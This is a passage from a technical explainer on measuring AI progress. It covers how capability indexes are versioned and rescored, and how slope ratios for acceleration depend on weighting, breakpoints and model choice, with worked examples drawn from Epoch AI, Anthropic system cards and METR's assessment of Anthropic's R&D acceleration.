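Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a rating of 1,500 contributes 7.5 points to the index. If the model's live rating later fell to 1,400, its contribution would stay at 7.5 points rather than drop to 6.75. Because the range is fixed, a new leader also doesn't lower other models' scores, as it would if the best model always counted as 100%.

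Ratings frozen on different dates may not be fully comparable, because the opponents and judges may have changed. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the judges on both of its Elo tests and then changed the statistical model behind the ratings. Raschka (2026), who copies the index into a gallery of model designs, warns that the AA-Briefcase rating shown on a model's page can differ from the frozen rating used in its index total.

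Freezing can't join two versions of a test. Fable 5's rating fell 114 points, from 1,932 on the first version of GDPval-AA to 1,818 on the second, while Opus 4.8's fell 252 points, from 1,890 to 1,638. Artificial Analysis had shifted the scale to put human experts at 1,000, but that alone would have moved both ratings equally. Unless the difference is due to chance, the new judges, longer turn limit or other changes affected the two models differently.

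Regrading works better when only the marking changes. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds and regraded the answers, so that slow but correct code would pass. In version 5.0.1, it regraded every model on CritPt v2. Sometimes a grader has to be replaced because it is a commercial model and its developer withdraws it, as happened with the graders of both AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA during version 4.0.

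The update to version 4.1.1 had only a small effect on scores. It replaced the graders of three tests and updated τ³-Banking. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), most models moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. Opus 5 went from 61 to 63. An analyst could reasonably ignore a change of this size when comparing models from different years, though it could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

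### Which older models get new scores

Artificial Analysis moved all its published results to version 4.1.1. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) still used the index to describe which companies had led since late 2022. Version 5.0 broke the continuity of that record. In Raschka's snapshot of 2 November 2026, only 15 of the 87 models with pages on the Artificial Analysis site had a version 5.0 total. Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to the ECI that month because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5.

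Cost is a likely reason. A full run of version 4.0 cost $988 for Gemini 3 Pro, $2,322 for GPT-5.2 and $9,940 for Fable 5. Older models also attract fewer buyers. GPT-5.2 led the index in January, but Artificial Analysis's *GPT-5.2* page already lists it as deprecated and recommends GPT-5.4 instead. Artificial Analysis still measures the older model's performance in use, but every 18 hours instead of every 6.

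Some listed totals are estimates. Raschka notes that a model's page may show an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending. Analysts should exclude estimates when choosing models to link two versions. If an estimate was based on the model's score on an earlier version, the link would be circular.

### When to restart the scale

Restarting the index makes the most sense for someone choosing a model today. Three of the tests in version 3.0 left models little room to improve, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 90% on MMLU-Pro and 97% on AIME 2025. Replacing them also limits how much models can gain from training on public questions. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2 and 45% in 4.3. IT之家 reports a share of 60% in version 5.0.

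Restarting an index with new tests doesn't always separate the leading models at once. The top three models were within three points of each other on version 3.0 and within two on version 4.0. Later versions separated models more. Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4 points on version 4.0 and by 10 on version 4.1. IT之家 reports that between versions 4.3 and 5, the gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and doubled to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

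The wider spread of scores can also mislead anyone who compares versions. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. It attributes the change to private questions, which remove the advantage of training on public ones. The wider scale must explain part of the change, but the gap quadrupled, while the differences between effort settings grew only by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The new tests may also require skills that the open models lack. The larger gap does not mean that open models fell further behind during October.

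Restarting the index too often makes it harder to use even for buyers, who can't compare this month's score with one they noted last month. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major model launches. It then released version 4.2 ahead of the planned version 5 because models were improving quickly, and version 4.3 followed the same month.

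A restarted average is unsuitable for tracking long-run progress unless someone re-runs the old models, as METR did for part of its series. In *AI Trends*, Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time and the Intelligence Index to rank current models.

Anyone who stores the index's scores should record the version and date with each one. Raschka's gallery keeps the totals for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields, and leaves the version 5.0 field blank when that score is missing instead of filling it with the older one.

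## Estimating the pace of progress from the combined scores

Once old and new models have values on one scale, an analyst can plot each value against the model's release date and fit a line. The slope of the line is the estimated pace of progress. Analysts who agree on every value can still get quite different slopes, because they may include different models or weight them differently.

### A trend through four points

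Suppose the best models of four successive years have capabilities of 100, 108, 116 and 131. If $t_i$ is the year, $y_i$ the capability and $w_i$ the weight of each point, the slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i w_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar y$ are weighted averages. The table compares three choices of weights.

| Treatment | Weights, oldest first | Slope per year | Forecast for the next year | Effective number of points |
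|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10.1 | 139 | 4 |
| Halved for each year of age | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 11.2 | 141 | 2.6 |
| Last two points only | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 15 | 146 | 2 |

The last column is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted data points that would be about as informative as the weighted set. Discounting older points reduces it by about a third. It also makes the slope depend more on the newest model. If that model's value were one point higher, the slope would rise by 0.30 with equal weights, 0.45 with halving weights, and 1.00 with only the last two data points.

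The forecasts differ because the last step, from 116 to 131, is almost twice as large as the earlier ones. The best guide to the near future is 15 points a year if progress has really sped up, but equal weights are safer if the newest value is too high by chance. Four values are too few to tell which is true. With a standard deviation of 2 points in each value, the last step exceeds the earlier pace by 7 points with a standard deviation of 3.7, so chance is still a plausible explanation.

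Analysts often measure a change in pace as a slope ratio, the rate of growth after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. With a breakpoint in the third year, the ratio here is 15/8, or 1.9. With a breakpoint in the second year, the later line is fitted to the last three points and has a slope of 11.5, so the ratio is 1.4. A breakpoint gives every earlier point a weight of zero in the estimate of the current pace. Leaving models or benchmarks out of the data has a similar effect.

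### Searching for a break

An analyst can also estimate the date of the breakpoint from the data. Ho and colleagues did this by fitting two joined lines to the best models in their data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was more than twice the slope before it. The fit put the break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. The ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold.

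Tests on artificial data show how far such a result can be trusted. When the pace of progress suddenly doubled for all models, the method detected the change within two or three months at a moderate level of noise. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

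The method also detected acceleration in artificial data that had none, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The search for a date probably contributes to these false positives, because it tests many possible dates and one will often look like a real break by chance.

A short calculation shows how much an alarm is worth. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that an acceleration is as likely as not, and suppose the method never misses a real one. After an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration is

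$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.38} = 72\%$$

With the lowest false-alarm rate it would be 88%, and with the highest 65%. Ho and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to flag periods for further investigation. The 2024 break did not reach the alarm threshold, but they cite one piece of outside support for it. METR's original time horizon study found signs that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

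### Four measures and how much they share

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To test each curve, Epoch AI fitted it to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors in predicting results over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This is a harder test than searching for the best-fitting break, because a break that arose by chance should predict later models' scores badly.

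Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted individual measures about as well, so the data don't show whether the new pace is constant or still rising.

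Epoch AI checked whether its result depended on its choice of models. It tried only models that beat all earlier ones, only the main numbered releases of three companies, and the best score available on each day. In a fourth version, it drew a straight line between successive records so that periods with many small releases would not get extra weight. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

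WeirdML was the only index that a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, unlike in the work that recent training has emphasised. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

This exception is relevant to the general objection that people build benchmarks in response to models. Suppose two equally capable models each solve 60% of a large set of questions, and their successes are unrelated. If a benchmark's builders keep only the questions that the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 60%. A fit that included both scores would treat the difference as progress. Excluding the older model's score on that benchmark removes this particular error.

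Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models efficiently. These measures are good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but much weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to check. The steady WeirdML trend is also a reason not to assume that progress on those tasks sped up.

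Agreement between three measures would be most convincing if their errors were independent. They are not, because FrontierMath is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index. If $k$ equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. Three measures with a correlation of 0.7, for example, would be worth only 1.25. METR's horizons are the most useful of the three as a check, because they use METR's own tasks and a unit based on human working time. Even so, they cover many of the same models and similar skills, and the choice of tasks affects their trend, too. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when METR (2026) changed the test suite.

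### The current frontier trend

Epoch AI later repeated part of the analysis with ECI data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models have improved by 14.2 points a year since September 2024. That is 2.2 times the rate for the best models without reasoning, which improved by 6.4 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This ratio leaves out a one-time gain when the first reasoning models came out. Their trend line started almost 5 points above the line for models without reasoning, which is about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

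The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4. Its value is 126.2, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, reached only 126.5 almost a year later. The next table shows the results of refitting lines to Epoch AI's published values with different choices of models and breakpoints. Each row uses only models that beat all earlier ones in the group.

| Comparison | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
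|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models from GPT-4, then reasoning models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| The same, starting 18 days earlier with LLaMA-65B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| The same, starting with Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| All models from Claude 3 Opus, split at October 2025 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude models only, split at October 2025 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude models only, without Claude Fable 5 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 1.2 |

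Epoch AI left out LLaMA-65B because it judged GPT-4 to be the first frontier model in the data. This is sensible, since LLaMA-65B is 16 points lower and came first only because the record starts there. Removing GPT-4 is harder to justify, because it was the best model for most of a year. Without it, the acceleration shrinks from 2.2 to 1.3, so giving GPT-4 a low weight because of its age would discard most of the evidence that progress had sped up.

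The fourth row, on the same scale, shows almost no acceleration. Its earlier period, from early 2024 to October 2025, already includes the jump to reasoning models, so it compares two fast periods. Both ratios are correct. Progress since late 2024 has been much faster than in 2023, but on the ECI the frontier as a whole has not clearly sped up again since October 2025.

### The slope ratio in Anthropic's system cards

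Anthropic reported two very different slope ratios for a single model. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company fitted the AECI values of its frontier models with breakpoints at two earlier releases.

| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

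The rates before the break are almost equal, so nearly all the difference comes from the period after it. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6. Over 61 days, an error of 3 points in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope by 18 points a year and the ratio by 1.1. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the same error would have less than half the effect. The ratio of 4.3 therefore mainly measures the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and is a poor estimate of a lasting pace.

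An error of 3 points is quite possible because of how the AECI links its tests. Most models probably have no results on Anthropic's unpublished tests, so the estimated difficulty and slope of such a test depend on a few Claude models that have also taken public tests. Suppose Opus 4.6 scored 27% on an internal test and its successor scored 50%. If the test's slope is 0.10, the successor is 9.9 points more capable. If the slope is 0.15, it is 6.6 points more capable. Over 61 days, the same scores would therefore correspond to a gain of about 60 or 40 points a year, depending on the slope.

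A sudden jump in scores can also have more than one explanation. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model is about five times as large. Increasing a model's size can bring gains forward, but a developer can't keep increasing size at that rate. The article describes this explanation as more likely than a feedback loop in which AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress.

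The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, supports the idea of a step. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, it didn't count as a frontier model and didn't affect the slope ratio. That rule makes sense for tracking how good the best model is, but it leaves out a new model close to the old trend, which is relevant to whether research has become faster in general.

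The earlier rate also fell from 15.7 to 13.6 between the two cards, probably in part because Anthropic corrected the scaling error in its first chart. One advantage of reporting ratios is that such a correction doesn't affect them, since it multiplies every slope by the same factor.

Anthropic's autumn estimates were much closer to the lower of the two ratios. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

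### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the AECI of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November.

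The figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them by their codenames. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. These models are at the recent end of the line, where each point affects the slope most.

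The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval. At an earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, it amounts to less than 3 points after one year. The unreleased models matter more as evidence about the shape of the trend. As thezvi points out, the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise constant pace. The last two rows of the table of ECI slopes give this some support, since the pace of improvement in the released Claude models rose by a factor of 1.4 with Fable 5 and 1.2 without it. The newer models extend the record past the jump, and thezvi argues that a single jump no longer fits once they are included.

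Unreleased models, however, are hard to date consistently with released ones. Analysts usually date a released model by its release, but an unreleased one has only the date when its training ended or when staff began to use it. If the last model in the series would have come out two months after that date, twelve months of progress would appear to have taken ten, and a true ratio of 1.9 would look like 2.3. The safest solution is to use the end of training for every model, where the developer will provide that date.

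METR's alternative analyses produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The low end of this range falls well below the 95% interval, which suggests that the choice of method adds uncertainty the interval doesn't cover. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

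#### If the old scores are too low

Old scores may well understate what old models could do, since evaluators ran many of those models with weaker harnesses and smaller token budgets. How correcting the scores changes a slope ratio depends on which ones are too low, so correction does not always make recent progress look slower, as the four-point example shows.

| Correction | Early pace | Latest step | Slope ratio |
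|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| First value raised from 100 to 104 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Third value raised from 116 to 120 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| First three values all raised by 4 | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |

The score of the model just before the break matters most, because changing it raises one slope and lowers the other. For the AECI, those models are the Claude models of mid-2025, so they would be the best choice if Anthropic re-ran only a few old models in its current harness. Their scores might not move in the expected direction. When METR re-ran two GPT-4 versions on its new tasks, their time horizons became shorter.

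According to Infobae, METR is also concerned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the ratio would be misleading even if all the values were correct. A company that falls behind its rivals and then catches up will show an acceleration even if the frontier advances steadily. This could explain part of the difference between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers.

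#### If the units are unequal

METR's ratio implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. This estimate comes from extending the earlier trend line upwards, since no model reached the new levels at that pace. It assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

Test scores only partly support that assumption. The values 100, 108, 116 and 131 put four models in the same order as 100, 108, 116 and 124, but only the first series shows acceleration. The difference between the two series depends on the assumed curve between capability and score. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the S-shaped curve makes the step from 50% to 90% worth 22 points of capability and the step from 90% to 99% worth 24. A straight line that is equally steep at 50% makes them worth 16 and 4. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes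 fitted their data about equally well, so the fit alone gives little reason to prefer one.

The problem is worst when new models score near the maximum. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated. Adding harder tests helps because a model's value then comes mainly from scores in the middle of the range, where the two curves are similar. An analyst can also fit the scale separately with each curve and check whether the slope ratio stays similar.

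Time horizons partly answer the objection, since an hour of human work has a meaning outside the statistical model. Epoch AI found an acceleration in time horizons as well as in the ECI, but it used the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in hours, a horizon that doubles every six months accelerates even though its doubling time is constant. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" therefore depends on the scale, which a report should name.

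#### What outsiders can check

METR thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. The AECI trend can't establish either conclusion, because a slope ratio measures a change of pace, not its cause. METR relied on internal evidence, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster.

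The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

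Both the 95% interval and the wider range from alternative analyses include values above and below 2. Whether a rule set at exactly 2 takes effect would therefore depend as much on the choice of breakpoint, models and benchmarks as on the models themselves. The rule would work better if the developer fixed those choices in advance, or acted when the upper end of the interval crossed 2.

The AECI could also understate progress. In a German reprint of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR lists evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world effects. It also says that the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers may have exaggerated the acceleration. These errors would push the estimate in opposite directions, and METR gives no figure for either, so giving a wide range is more justified than adjusting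 the estimate.

### Reporting the result

Readers can judge a trend much better if they can see how much it depends on the old data. The table shows this for the 18 models since GPT-4 that each had the highest ECI of any model when it was released.

| Treatment of old data | Models used | Points a year | Forecast for 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at full weight | 18 | 13.6 | 168.7 |
| Discounted, with weights that halve every year | 18 (equivalent to 14.3) | 14.7 | 170.5 |
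| Removed before September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 | 170.0 |
| Removed before June 2025 | 9 | 15.8 | 171.5 |

The forecasts differ by less than 3 points, or about two months of progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date, from 166.2 to 176.4, is more than three times as wide as that difference, so the choice of half-life matters little here. The single line gives such similar results partly because it is fitted across the jump to reasoning models, and because only five of the 18 models came out before September 2024. The slope ratios from the same data were far more sensitive, ranging from 1.1 to 2.2, so a table like this one can't replace a separate check on any claim of acceleration.

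A full report of a trend would include these steps:

1. Give the slope and a forecast with the old data kept, discounted and removed, and state the half-life and the cutoff date.
2. Choose the breakpoint before seeing the newest results. If that is no longer possible, give the slope ratio for every plausible breakpoint.
3. List the models in the fit and the rule for choosing them. Refit the trend without the first model, without the last one, and without the ones on either side of the break.
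4. Repeat the fit without saturated benchmarks, without unpublished ones, and without scores that only the developer has reported.
5. For each score, record the model's release date, the benchmark version and the measurement date. For the scale as a whole, record the date of the edition.
6. Name the unit, such as ECI points or doublings of the time horizon, and say whether the result changes on another scale.

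Measurement dates are the easiest of these to leave out, because most charts show only release dates on the horizontal axis. If evaluators tested a 2023 model in 2023 and its successors with a 2026 harness, part of the slope may come from the change in harness. Readers have no reason to suspect this unless the report gives both dates. The date of the edition also matters. Epoch AI downloaded its data on 1 September 2026, and the newest model on its frontier line is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Its rate of 14 points a year describes releases from September 2024 to June 2026, so quoting it for December means extrapolating by half a year.
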